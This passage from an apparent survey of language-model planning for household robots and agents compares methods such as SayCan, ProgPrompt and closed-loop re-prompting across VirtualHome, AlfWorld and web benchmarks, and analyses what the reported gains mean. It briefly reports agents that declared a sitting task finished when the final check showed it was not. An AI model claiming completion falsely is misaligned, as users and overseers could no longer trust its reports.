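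Because a plan can obey every precondition and still miss the goal, the system also searches through alternatives. Its method, Monte Carlo tree search, tries many continuations and concentrates on those that the language model finds likely or that have led to good results. A plan π that ends in state s_π has the value

V(π) = R if s_π meets the goal G, and otherwise −h(s_π, G) − λ|π|

R is a fixed reward, h estimates how much remains to be done, and λ|π| penalizes long plans. The search tests plans against the written rules, not in the house, so the character still carries out only one plan.

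Albinhassan and colleagues tested the system on 200 VirtualHome tasks and on 134 tasks in a visual version of AlfWorld. For comparison, a direct policy used the same Qwen models to choose one action at a time from the current image. The other rows give results for the system without constraints, search or both in its second phase. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, by model size in billions of weights.

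| Method | VirtualHome 4B | 9B | 27B | AlfWorld 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct policy | 5.5 | 10.0 | 62.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 26.9 |
| Exploration, then an ordinary plan | 66.0 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 15.4 |
| Exploration and constraints | 84.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 24.0 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
| Exploration and search | 78.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 | 4.8 | 22.3 | 29.2 |
| Full system | 94.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 90.3 | 97.8 | 95.5 |

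The smallest full system did better than the largest direct policy in both environments, but only part of the gain came from constraints. In VirtualHome, the 4B model's success rate rose from 5.5% to 66.0% when it had a list of facts to plan from, before the software constrained its output. For the 27B model, the list made no difference, and constraints raised success from 61.0% to 98.5%. In AlfWorld, where tasks are longer and involve more objects, the models needed both constraints and search.

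The direct policies often failed to use error messages. In VirtualHome, the 4B model repeated the same request after 74.5% of failed actions. The 27B model did so after only 8.3%, but it still ran out of steps in 37% of tasks. Letting the models reason at length before planning did not make up for the lack of constraints either. With reasoning on, the 27B model completed 59.0% of VirtualHome tasks when given the same list of facts.

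A stronger model, Gemini-3-Flash, narrowed the gap. It completed 91.0% of the VirtualHome tasks as a direct policy. Over three further runs with more reasoning, it averaged 87.2%, which was not significantly different from the 4B system's 94.5%. In AlfWorld, the corresponding figures were only 50.8% and 55.0%.

The constraints guarantee that every action in a plan can run according to the PDDL rules. That guarantee holds in the house only if the rules are right and the exploration phase has identified the right objects. Most of the remaining failures came from exploration, for example when the model overlooked a fork that blended into the tabletop. The full system typically used four to six images per task, compared with 13 to 34 for direct policies.

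The 2022 method needed a task name, a list of permitted steps and a collection of example plans. Albinhassan and colleagues needed a complete set of rules for the actions, a way to observe the house, control over each token and a formal goal, which they took from the benchmarks' annotations. The goal is the hardest to supply for everyday requests. Their VirtualHome tasks were putting things in a dishwasher, microwave or fridge and preparing food. Unlike "Entertain" or "Decorate it", these tasks have a final state that software can check.

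## Giving the model information about the scene and the robot's abilities

Semantic translation corrects the wording of a step, but "grab milk" still fails if the fridge is closed, and in 2022 GPT-3 had no access to that information. Huang and colleagues listed this among the limits of their work and compared it to the way VirtualHome's plans were written, by workers who also had to imagine the house. Later methods supply facts about the house or the robot before the model chooses a step.

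| Information supplied | An error it can prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| List of actions | "Microwave the milk", when no such command exists | The command is valid but impossible at that moment |
| List of objects | Hanging keys on a hook that the house doesn't have | The object is inside a closed cabinet |
| Objects' locations and states | Opening a fridge that is already open | The model omits a step even though the prompt shows it is needed |
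| Estimate of whether an action will succeed now | Grabbing milk from a closed fridge | The estimate is wrong, or the action works but doesn't help with the task |

### Matching steps to objects in the house

In *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models*, Maitrey Gramopadhye and Daniel Szafir extended the 2022 method with a list of the objects in the house and their locations. Besides translating the model's phrases into permitted steps, the software assigns a particular object to each noun. It ranks the results by a weighted sum of five scores. Two of them, for the phrase's probability and its similarity to the permitted step, come from the 2022 method, and three are new:

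- how closely the noun matches the name of an object in the house
- how related that object is to the others in the plan, according to the language model
- how near the object is to whatever the character used in the previous step

The last score is exp(−d/100), where d is the distance, so nearby objects score higher. A penalty for repeating the same action on the same object makes the character more likely to choose a different one. In the plan for "Open curtains", the character opens three different curtains, which the 2022 method could not specify.

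Selecting by distance can also give the wrong object. In the printed plan for "Sleep", the character grabs pillow 239, finds the bed and then puts pillow 240 on it. Pillow 240 was probably nearer the bed, and none of the five scores depends on what the character is holding.

The house also influences the choice of example. Besides comparing task names, the software measures how much the two houses have in common:

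S(E, E′) = ½ · [overlap of objects + overlap of relations]

Each overlap is the number of items the two scene graphs share, divided by the number that appear in either. For "Play video games", the most similar task name might be "Play board games", but "Use the computer" involves more of the same objects.

### What the 310% improvement means

Gramopadhye and Szafir tested the method on 100 tasks with GPT2-large, a much smaller model than GPT-3.

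| Method | Executability | Correctness | LCS similarity | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 method | 16.4% | 33.3% | 8.8% | 5.6 |
| With information about the house | 50.8% | 49.0% | 10.9% | 8.4 |

The abstract reports improvements of 310% in executability and 147% in correctness, but these figures are the new scores as percentages of the old ones. The actual increases are 210% and 47%, or 34 and 16 percentage points. The increase in executability looks so large because the baseline was low. The same 34 points would have been an increase of about 69% from a baseline of 50%.

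Gramopadhye and Szafir also defined executability and correctness differently from Huang and colleagues. Their executability is the percentage of a plan's steps that run before one fails, so a plan that stops halfway scores 50%. Under the 2022 definition, it would have scored zero. Correctness compares the changes a plan makes to the house with those made by a human plan. This measure seems generous to plans that do very little. With the smallest GPT-2, plans averaged about one step and still scored 33.4%, the same as the baseline.

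Most of the gain came from matching nouns to real objects. On their own, the two scores for an object's name and relevance raised executability to 43.9%. But the method makes little use of objects' states. They affect which example goes into the prompt but not how the software ranks the steps, so it can find the right fridge without accounting for the closed door.

### When a needed object is missing

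A model should also be able to tell from an object list when a task is impossible. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested this by altering the scene descriptions in the Embodied Agent Interface benchmark. The models had to turn a request into a formal goal using the objects listed. In one test, the list omitted some of the objects the task required, and in another, it omitted all of them. The table shows how often the missing objects still appeared in the models' goals for VirtualHome.

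| Model | Some needed objects missing | All needed objects missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o | 31.1% | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 39.0% | 47.1% |

Reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse in both tests. In BEHAVIOR, whose task descriptions are closer to the required goals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash never mentioned the missing objects when all of them were gone.

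Even when the models kept to the list, their goals were not always sensible. When asked to turn on a washing machine that wasn't there, one model gave turning on the shower as the goal. Another model's output stated that the house had no cat to pick up and stroke, then gave picking up some clothes as the goal. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble rejecting impossible tasks. They tested goals rather than lists of steps, and newer models may do better, but the examples show why a prompt with an object list also needs to let the model decline the task.

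### SayCan and the chance of success

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, took a different approach with a real robot. Their system, SayCan, never asks the language model to write a step. It has a fixed list of 551 skills, such as "pick up the apple", and the model assigns a probability to each description as the next step in carrying out the instruction. A second network looks at the robot's camera image and estimates whether the skill would succeed at that moment. SayCan multiplies the two:

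p(progress | i, s, ℓ) ∝ p(success | s, ℓ) · p(ℓ | i)

Here i is the instruction, s is the current state and ℓ is the skill's description. The formula assumes that a failed skill makes no progress. It also treats the language model's probability for the description as the probability that the skill is the right one. This is a strong assumption, because a phrase can be likely for other reasons.

Suppose a robot with suitable skills stands at a closed fridge and has to give milk to a cat. The numbers are invented.

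| Skill | Language model | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab milk | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Open fridge | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| Sit on sofa | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |

The language model alone would rank "Grab milk" highest. The product is highest for "Open fridge", while "Sit on sofa" scores low because it is possible but useless. After the robot opens the fridge, SayCan adds that step to the prompt and recalculates every score using a new image. "Grab milk" now has a good chance of success and should score highest.

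The estimates come from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from attempts that earn a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward equals the probability of success. The language model, PaLM, stayed frozen, but the robot's skills and the estimates required a great deal of training. Ahn and colleagues also trained some skills by imitating people, because skills trained this way worked better, but still took the estimates from reinforcement learning. An estimate may therefore be for a different controller from the one that moves the arm.

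### Good plans that the robot could not carry out

Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions in the mock kitchen where it had learned its skills and in a real office kitchen. Three raters judged whether each plan would do what the person asked, and three watched the robot to judge whether it succeeded. A plan or execution counted as a success if at least two of its three raters agreed that it was.

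| Instructions | Correct plan | Successful execution |
|---|---|---|
| All 101, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| All 101, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| Long tasks, mock kitchen | 73% | 47% |
| Explicitly worded tasks, real kitchen | 93% | 47% |
| 21 tasks with drawers, added later | 100% | 33% |

In the move to the real kitchen, planning fell by three points, but execution fell by 14. The gap between planning and execution measures failures that a correct plan cannot prevent, such as the robot's hand failing to open a drawer. VirtualHome doesn't simulate such failures, so even a perfect executability score there would be weak evidence that a robot could do the same task.

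In the mock kitchen, 67% of plans were correct without the estimates of success, and 84% were correct with them. The paper's introduction describes the improvement as nearly double, but it is more accurate to say that the share of wrong plans roughly halved. Ahn and colleagues also tried a version of semantic translation, which reached 74%.

The estimates helped most when the robot started partway through a task, for example when it was already holding the can it had to deliver. In these cases, the share of correct plans rose from 18% to 64%, and most of the remaining failures came from wrong estimates. Because SayCan multiplies the language model's score for each skill by the estimate, an estimate near zero can rule out the right skill however high the language model's score is.

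Across all instructions, Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the estimates. On long tasks, PaLM often stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. A feasible next step can also lead to a dead end later, because the formula scores only one step at a time. The robot has one arm, so it has to put chips taken from a drawer on the counter before it can close the drawer, and the language model has to supply that order.

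### Plans written as programs

SayCan has to score every skill at every step, which is impractical when there are tens of thousands of combinations. *ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) went back to letting the model write the plan, but gave it a prompt written as Python code. GPT-3 and Codex were trained on plenty of code, and programs usually begin by listing the available functions.

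The prompt imports the robot's actions, lists the objects in the house and gives a few complete plans as functions. It ends with the name of a new function for the model to fill in. In the same notation, a prompt and the start of a plan for fetching milk could look like this:

```
from actions import find, open, grab, putin
objects = ['fridge', 'milk', 'bowl', 'table']

def fetch_milk():
    # 1: take the milk out of the fridge
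    assert('close' to 'fridge')
        else: find('fridge')
    assert('fridge' is 'opened')
        else: open('fridge')
    grab('milk')
```

An *assertion* checks a precondition when the plan runs. If the fridge is already open, the program goes straight to the milk, and if it is closed, the program opens the door first. One plan can therefore work in both houses, even if the prompt says nothing about the door. In VirtualHome, software checks an assertion by giving the language model the relevant part of the scene graph and having it judge whether the condition holds. The comments, marked with #, divide the task into smaller parts.

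Singh and colleagues ran ten VirtualHome tasks five times each. A trial succeeded only if every goal condition held at the end. Their executability score is the share of actions that could run, so it cannot be compared with the 2022 figures.

| Prompt and model | Success | Actions that ran | Goal conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgPrompt, Codex | 40% | 90% | 72% |
| ProgPrompt, GPT-3 | 34% | 84% | 65% |
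| No assertions, GPT-3 | 28% | 82% | 56% |
| No assertions or comments, GPT-3 | 18% | 68% | 42% |
| Objects and examples in plain English, GPT-3 | 0% | 36% | 42% |
| Huang and colleagues' method, GPT-3 | 0% | 45% | 21% |

The plain-English prompt also listed the objects, yet no plan succeeded, so an object list is evidently not enough. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because Singh and colleagues used a fine-tuned GPT-2 to turn the plain-English steps into commands, and it could have added errors.

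The 34% success rate comes to 17 of 50 runs. Ten of the 17 successes were for "throw away apple" and "put salmon in the fridge", which succeeded every time. The prompt's examples included throwing away a lime and putting a wine glass in a cabinet, so the model had to change little more than the nouns. "Make toast" never succeeded, although all of its actions ran. Some of the failures may come from the scoring, which accepts only one final state and would mark a plan wrong for leaving the cooked salmon on the counter instead of the table.

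Replacing the object list was enough to move ProgPrompt to a different house. It scored 56% in each of two other VirtualHome scenes, and for "make dinner" it cooked chicken where it had previously cooked salmon. But the list doesn't include locations. When an object was inside a cabinet, the model sometimes wrote no step or assertion for opening the door.

### Choosing only from actions that are possible

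The most direct way to supply scene information is to work out which actions can run and show the model only those. *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics* does this with GPT-4o mini on the same ten tasks. At each step, software applies the planning rules to the current state to find the possible actions, splits them into lists of up to 100, and has the model choose the best action from each list. The model then picks one of these chosen actions.

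Every plan ran, but only 41% succeeded, slightly below the 47% that the paper gives for ProgPrompt's best version. When the model first wrote a rough plan and could refer to it while choosing, success rose to 69%. The list of possible actions prevents impossible steps but doesn't show which steps lead toward the goal. The rough plan provided that guidance, although GPT-4o mini wrote it without any information about the house.

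### How much scene information helps newer models

Prompts now usually include information about the scene. In *CausGround* (2026), even the simplest baseline gives the model an image of the scene, the available actions, a list of object names and the history so far. Recent experiments therefore tend to test whether a more organised description of the scene helps a model that already has an image of it.

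In *MomaGraph*, Ju, Liang and colleagues (2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions about household planning from several photographs of a room. They compared the models' direct answers with answers given after the models first wrote a scene graph of the relevant objects, including where they were and which objects controlled others, such as a knob that controlled a burner.

| Model | Photographs only | Scene graph written first |
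|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 71.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6% | 71.6% |

The graph raised scores by four or five points. The model had taken everything in it from the same photographs, so the gain came from organising the information before answering. GPT-3 could not see the room at all, and the experiment does not measure how much worse the models would do under that condition. The models also only had to choose the best of several answers, which is easier than writing a plan that runs.

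In *Open-Vocabulary Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph for Robot Perception and Teleoperation Planning* (2025), a separate system supplied the scene graph. Adding the graph to the images and instruction raised the plans' similarity to reference plans from 0.164 to 0.170, which is practically no difference. However, the measure penalises correct plans that are worded differently from the reference.

A full description of the scene helps more when the request leaves things out. *TaskGround* (Li et al.) gives the example of a grandmother who tells her robot that rain is coming into the office and asks for her cup and a small table. She doesn't mention that the window is open or the cup is dirty, but both facts are in the scene description. However, the scene description can't make up for everything a request leaves out. When the instructions in *VagueBench* (2026) no longer identified the objects clearly,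 models often failed to produce a complete plan.

Facts about the scene also don't specify which rule a model should apply to them. Missing steps remained the main cause of failure in the 2024 Embodied Agent Interface tests, even though the tests supplied the objects' starting states.

### The costs of perception, skills and long prompts

VirtualHome provides a perfect list of objects and their states, whereas a robot has to build one from its cameras. Singh and colleagues used an object detector to make the list for their real robot arm. One sorting task failed because the system mistook a soup can for a bottle. They also had to leave out the assertions because the equipment could not track the state of the scene reliably. Ju and colleagues trained a model to write scene graphs and tested it on a real robot in a task involving lights, a remote control and a monitor. The graph was correct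 in eight of ten trials, and the robot completed the task in seven.

A fixed list of skills limits what any plan can include. SayCan's 551 skills covered only 17 objects, and each new skill needed a controller, an estimate of its chance of success and usually an example in the prompt. Adding a function to ProgPrompt's import line is much easier, but the function still needs an implementation that can carry out the action.

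Long descriptions take a lot of computation to process and can make the relevant facts hard for the model to find. One VirtualHome scene has about 450 objects and more than 14,000 relations between them. The system in *TaskGround* first gives the model a short inventory and asks which items matter, then adds back only those items' surroundings and relations. This cut the number of input tokens by a factor of up to 18. With this system, Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run locally, performed about as well as GPT-5 did with the full scene. The shorter description was only part of the reason, because the system also added missing goals from a set of household rules and used a fixed program to handle preconditions such as opening a container.

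*SG-CoT* (2026) starts the prompt with only the detected objects and the types of relation in the scene graph. The model can then request more details while it reasons, or ask the user a question. Local models have another advantage in a home, where a full record of the contents can reveal the family's daily routine. Li and colleagues consider it undesirable to rely solely on an outside company's model to process such a record.

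## Correcting the plan with feedback during execution

A description of the scene goes out of date as soon as the robot moves something. In closed-loop planning, the result of each step can influence the next one:

1. The model writes a step.
2. The robot or simulator tries to carry it out.
3. Software adds the result to the prompt, as an error message or a new description of the scene.
4. The model continues from the longer prompt.

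The cycle repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit on attempts.

SayCan took a new camera image after every step, but its language model received no report when an action failed. *Inner Monologue* (2022) added such reports to the prompt of a robot's language model and described three kinds of feedback. Success detection reports whether the last action worked. Passive scene description provides information, such as a list of visible objects, after each step without a request. In active scene description, the model generates a question, such as what is in the drawer, and a person or another model answers it.

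### Correcting a precondition error

In *Planning with Large Language Models via Corrective Re-prompting* (2022), Raman, Cohen and colleagues added VirtualHome's error messages to Huang and colleagues' method. They kept the 88 test tasks and seven homes, and used a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. As before, GPT-3 writes a step and software translates it into the closest permitted one. If the step cannot run, the software rewrites the error message as a short first-person sentence and adds the words "A correct step would be to", which GPT-3 completes with a different step.

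The table follows their printed plan for "Put away groceries".

| Step | Result | Added to the prompt after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to kitchen | Runs | – |
| Walk to fridge | Runs | – |
| Open fridge | Runs | – |
| Put groceries in fridge | Fails | "Error: I don't have the food. A correct step would be to" |
| Walk to groceries | Runs | – |
| Grab groceries | Runs | – |
| Put groceries in folder | Fails | "Error: putin folder is not allowed. A correct step would be to" |
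| Walk to pantry | Runs | – |
| Put groceries on pantry | Runs | – |

The first error is a missing step. The only feedback is that the character doesn't have the food, and GPT-3 responds with the two steps needed to get it. Without feedback, the 2022 method produced the same first four steps and failed at the fourth.

The second error probably came from translation, since a folder is an odd place for groceries. The step failed only because VirtualHome doesn't let anything be put in the folder. Otherwise, the character would have put the groceries there and the loop would have continued without an error.

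In Raman and colleagues' tests without feedback, the most common error was also acting on an object that the character wasn't holding, which accounted for 34.8% of errors on average across four language models. Raman and colleagues generated a separate plan for every combination of task and home, because the same task can need different corrections in different homes.

### How much the error message helps

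Raman and colleagues tried three versions of the message. The shortest stated only that the task had failed, the second named the action and object, and the third also gave the cause. For comparison, they tested re-sampling, which used no message. When a step failed, software went down the list of candidate steps until it found one that could run. Four people judged whether each plan would complete its task.

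| Method | Plans that ran | Judged correct | Correct and executable | Corrections per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 method, no feedback | 78.35% | 46.12% | 36.08% | – |
| Re-sampling, no message | 96.59% | 28.69% | 28.69% | 4.08 |
| Message that the task failed | 96.27% | 30.11% | 30.11% | 0.50 |
| Message with action and object | 96.45% | 30.40% | 30.40% | 0.53 |
| Message with the cause | 98.86% | 41.76% | 41.76% | 0.29 |

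The abstract reports that error messages improved both executability and correctness, which is true compared with re-sampling. Compared with the 2022 method, however, even the best version lowered overall correctness from 46% to 42%, though it raised the share of plans that were both correct and executable from 36% to 42%. With 88 tasks and four raters, these changes could be due to chance.

Re-sampling reached 96.59% executability without giving GPT-3 any feedback, so nearly all the gain came from letting it try again. But a step that can run is not necessarily useful, and re-sampling had the lowest correctness. The two messages that didn't state a cause got only five or six more "yes" votes than re-sampling, out of 352. Adding the cause raised correctness by 13 points over re-sampling and required far fewer corrections.

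VirtualHome can report why an action failed because its software checks each precondition separately. A robot whose gripper closes on nothing may detect the failure without knowing whether the cup was too far away, too slippery or missing. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this and designed the shorter messages for robots that can tell only whether an action is possible.

Some corrected plans also end too soon. The correction removes the error, but the character never carries out the step that caused it. In the printed plan for "Prepare pot of boiling water", the character switches on the stove and tries to put the pot on it without holding the pot. GPT-3's correction is "Find pot", and the plan stops there, with the stove on and nothing on it. In the plan for emptying and filling the dishwasher, the character tries to switch off the tap from too far away. GPT-3's correction is "Walk to faucet",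 which is the last step, so the water keeps running.

### Why open-loop and closed-loop scores are not comparable

A closed loop is designed to give the planner facts about the house that Huang and colleagues' one-plan rule did not allow it to receive. The message "I don't have the food" contains information their planner never had, so the rise in executability from 78% to 99% does not show that GPT-3 became better at planning.

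Executability is also a much less informative measure when a planner can retry. A program that drew permitted steps at random and kept only those that ran would score close to 100% without a language model. Re-sampling works similarly, but it uses GPT-3's suggestions to choose which steps to try first.

The main argument for closed-loop tests is that deployed robots and software agents get feedback. A household robot can see that the fridge is closed, and a web agent can see whether a page changed after a click. A test that withholds this feedback imposes a restriction that few deployed agents face, and it penalises a model that would have recovered from its mistake immediately.

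Closed-loop tests are worth running, but their scores are not comparable with open-loop ones. An open-loop score estimates what a model can work out before it acts, which matters most when a failed attempt has serious consequences. A closed-loop score measures the combined performance of the model, the sensors and the error messages. To interpret it, a reader needs to know how many attempts the model had, what information it received after each one, and whether the environment was reset in between. The most useful closed-loop tests also check whether the model reached the goal, because a model that keeps retrying can get nearly every step to run without reaching it.

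### Current models in the Embodied Agent Arena

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, tested ten models that can process images. They used Embodied Agent Arena, an October 2026 benchmark that combines tasks from 32 existing sources with new ones. In each round of a planning task, the model writes a short Python program that can look around and act, the software runs the program, and the output goes into the next prompt. At the end, a separate program checks the state of the environment, so declaring the task finished does not count as success.

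The planning tasks include 21 from VirtualHome, which describes the scene with symbols instead of images. For these, a model had up to eight rounds and 16 actions in the environment. Another 40 household tasks use images, half from a visual version of AlfWorld and half from ALFRED, a related benchmark set in simulated 3D rooms. For these, a model had up to eight rounds and 120 actions. Each model attempted each task once. The last three models in the table have open weights.

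| Model | VirtualHome, out of 21 | Visual household tasks, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 19 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 19 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 12 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 12 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 11 | 4 |

The best models completed nearly all the VirtualHome tasks, but with only 21 tasks and a single run, small differences between models could easily be due to chance. If two models were equally good, a gap as large as the one between completing 20 tasks and 15 would still appear about 9% of the time. The gap between the top models and the open-weight ones is harder to explain by chance.

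Most models did much worse on the visual tasks. Qwen 3.8 Max solved 19 of 21 tasks in VirtualHome but only 5 of 40 with images. Vision may not be the only reason, because the two sets of tasks also differ in their commands and goals. Astra and Gemini 4 Argon solved about three-quarters of the visual tasks, far more than the other models.

These results cannot be compared with GPT-3's 2022 scores to measure progress, because the new models had feedback and information about the scene, and they had to reach a goal that software could check. Huang, Zhao and colleagues did not test the models without feedback, so it is unclear how many of the 20 tasks the best models could have solved with a single plan written in advance.

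### A valid action that misses the goal

One ALFRED task requires clean soap in the bathtub. DeepSeek's agent cleaned the soap and put it in an object called "Bathtub". The action ran without an error, but the agent met only one of the three goal conditions. ALFRED treats the tub's outer structure and its basin as separate objects, and the soap had to be in "BathtubBasin".

Gemini 3.8 Flash first made the same mistake, then picked up the soap again and put it in the basin, which met all three conditions. Qwen 3.8 Max also changed the destination, after inspecting the tub and washing the soap again. The difficulty comes partly from ALFRED's naming, which treats the bathtub and its basin as two objects. A person asked to put soap in the bathtub would not need to be told about both. But DeepSeek's agent received no error to correct, which shows why a model needs to check the result of an action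 as well as whether it ran.

Fixing an error does not guarantee success either. Huang, Zhao and colleagues also gave the models sequences from CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot arm has to reach five goals in order. Of the 100 attempts, 65 included a program that failed to run properly. In 62 of these, the model later wrote a program that did run, but only three went on to reach all five goals. Even when the code ran, the arm still had to grasp the right object and put it in the right place.

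An agent can also run out of rounds before it runs out of actions. In a text-based science task about moving an animal, DeepSeek's agent spent three of its eight rounds inspecting the environment and used up the rest with 89 of its 100 permitted actions left. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly treated a blue jay's egg as an animal and completed the task within the same limits.

### Separating bad plans from bad execution

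When a closed-loop agent fails, the final score does not show whether it had a bad plan or carried out a good one badly. Giving the agent a good plan is one way to find out. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, did this with 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding a shop's opening hours and setting that shop as the user's home store.

Experts marked the points necessary for each task. GPT-5-nano, a small, inexpensive model, turned these points into step-by-step plans, which the researchers corrected by hand. The same model then tried to carry out the plans, reading a text version of each page. It completed every step in 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. With the same plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%.

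GPT-5-nano also judged success. The researchers checked 50 of its final verdicts and agreed with 43, so the scores are approximate. Good plans were clearly not enough for these agents, but all three models are small, and the results may not apply to larger ones.

"Execution" has a broad meaning here, because the human plans averaged only about three steps. A step like "go to the ticket store section for the park" leaves the agent to decide which menus to open and which links to follow, so some execution failures are also planning failures at the level of individual clicks.

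The agents made poor use of feedback. About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions left the page unchanged, and 32% of its attempts to go directly to a web address led to pages that did not exist. In one example, the agent had to choose a theme park from a menu. When the selection failed, it twice clicked on the menu and tried the same selection again. Small Qwen models also often repeated failed requests in VirtualHome.

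Replanning worked better than retrying the same action. When a step failed repeatedly, Aghzal and colleagues had the model write a new plan once, either from scratch or from the last successful step. This improved step completion and overall success for GPT-5-nano, but Gemini gained little. The revised plans resembled the human plans less than the originals did. After exploring the site, the model could fit its plan to the pages it had found, even if an expert would have described the task differently.

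### Holding an agent to its plan

An agent can also write a plan and then ignore it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, first had models write a plan and then act under ReAct, choosing one action at a time with the plan in the prompt. They compared this with four *executors*, programs that control how an agent carries out its plan:

- The predefined executor follows a fixed plan.
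- The sequential executor carries out one step, then lets the model revise the rest.
- The hierarchical executor divides the task into subgoals and gives each one to a separate call to the model.
- The search executor carries out several complete plans, each from a fresh start, and a language model judges which attempt went best.

The table shows the share of 134 AlfWorld tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

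| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no plan | 44.0% | 53.5% | 11.2% |
| ReAct with a plan in the prompt | 48.0% | 54.0% | 15.3% |
| Predefined | 55.6% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| Sequential | 63.3% | 66.2% | 55.0% |
| Hierarchical | 84.0% | 71.4% | 60.0% |
| Search | 91.8% | 79.6% | 49.5% |

The abstract's main result, a rise in success rate from 48% to 92%, is for DeepSeek with the search executor. This executor tried an average of 3.3 plans per task and reset the game before each one, so part of the gain could come from the extra attempts. To test this, Oota and colleagues ran ordinary ReAct three times per task and used the same judge to pick the best attempt. DeepSeek's success rate rose only to 52.6%, or to 60.0% when a task counted as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded, so retrying alone does not explain its result. But with Qwen,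 ReAct solved 75.8% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, close to the search executor's 79.6%.

A robot cannot reset a kitchen after each attempt, so the hierarchical executor's 84% is a better guide to what DeepSeek might gain in practice. Comparing the predefined and sequential executors comes closest to isolating the effect of revising a plan. Revision raised success by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek, 11 for Qwen and 4 for Gemma.

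The executors did not all carry out the same plan, so the experiment does not completely separate planning from execution. DeepSeek's plans averaged about 6 steps with ReAct but 13 with the hierarchical executor. Some of the improvement may have come from dividing the task into smaller steps.

The quality of the written plan was only weakly related to success. A language model rated the plans from 0 to 3 without seeing how they turned out. DeepSeek's plans for ReAct averaged 2.84, while its plans for the search executor averaged 2.53 but succeeded almost twice as often. Across individual tasks, the correlation between plan quality and success was never above 0.19. The human ratings in 2022 were also a poor guide to what would happen when the agent acted.

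With ReAct, agents followed every step of their plans in order in only 21% to 27% of AlfWorld attempts. This estimate is rough because two people who checked 100 attempts agreed only 71% of the time. An agent is also sometimes right to leave its plan. If the plan was to get a mug from the countertop and the mug isn't there, the agent should look somewhere else.

Choosing an executor also remains a problem. When DeepSeek chose one itself for each task, it succeeded at 72.1% of tasks, well above ReAct but below the hierarchical and search executors. Across the models and benchmarks, Oota and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the models' choices suited individual tasks better than a random assignment that used each executor as often as the model did.

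### When feedback cannot help

Feedback comes after an action, which is too late if the action cannot be undone. If a robot pours milk where it wrongly expects a bowl, an error message cannot undo the spill. In Embodied Agent Arena, a program that crashed halfway left its changes in place, and the next program had to start from there. Agents could recover from some losses. In one CALVIN sequence, DeepSeek's agent failed to carry a block and spent 11 rounds retrieving it before it could start stacking. Claude Opus 5.5 moved from retrieving the block to stacking it in two rounds.

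The loop also can't correct an error that produces no message unless something checks for it. In another task, DeepSeek's agent had to put a ball in a bin. It moved the robot's gripper to within 2.8 millimetres of its intended position, but four separate checks showed that the gripper wasn't holding the ball, which had rolled away from where it started. A report on the arm's position alone would not have revealed the failure. Somebody has to design such checks for each kind of action and anticipate what could go wrong.

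A model can also stop too early because it wrongly treats the task as finished. In Huang, Zhao and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek each had to sit on the same couch. Both approached it, gave the command to sit, declared themselves seated and stopped. According to the final check, neither was seated. Gemini had stopped after 44 of the 101 permitted rounds and DeepSeek after 70, so neither could use its remaining rounds to try again. The check may be unusually strict, since none of the ten models passed any of the eight sitting tasks, and it does not show which condition these two missed.

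Asking the model to reconsider does not reliably fix its mistakes when it has no new input. Huang, Zhao and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 27B review its answers to 18 questions about the positions of objects in images. It corrected one wrong answer and changed two right answers to wrong ones. When it reviewed its answers with a cropped part of the image, it corrected two and changed four from right to wrong.

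## Plans that run to the end and still go wrong

Suppose a robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks it, and then chops vegetables for a salad on the same unwashed board. Every step runs, so the model never receives an error message, but the salad now carries bacteria from the chicken. Lu and colleagues built SIMMER, their benchmark of cooking tasks, to find errors of this kind as well as steps that cannot run. They distinguish three terms:

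- An *immediate failure* is a step whose preconditions don't hold, such as chopping a lettuce that is still in the fridge.
- A *latent failure* blocks no step but leaves the final result wrong or unsafe. The term comes from safety engineering, where it means an error that lies dormant until it combines with something else.
- An *irreversible failure* is a latent failure that no later step can repair. A cook who forgets to salt the soup can add salt later, but washing the board after chopping the vegetables does not clean the vegetables.

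### How the checker works

SIMMER has 77 actions and 262 objects, which combine into about 46,800 plausible interactions. They come from recipes on wikiHow and Instructables, two how-to websites. GPT-5.4 extracted them and drafted most of the rules, and Lu and colleagues corrected its output by hand.

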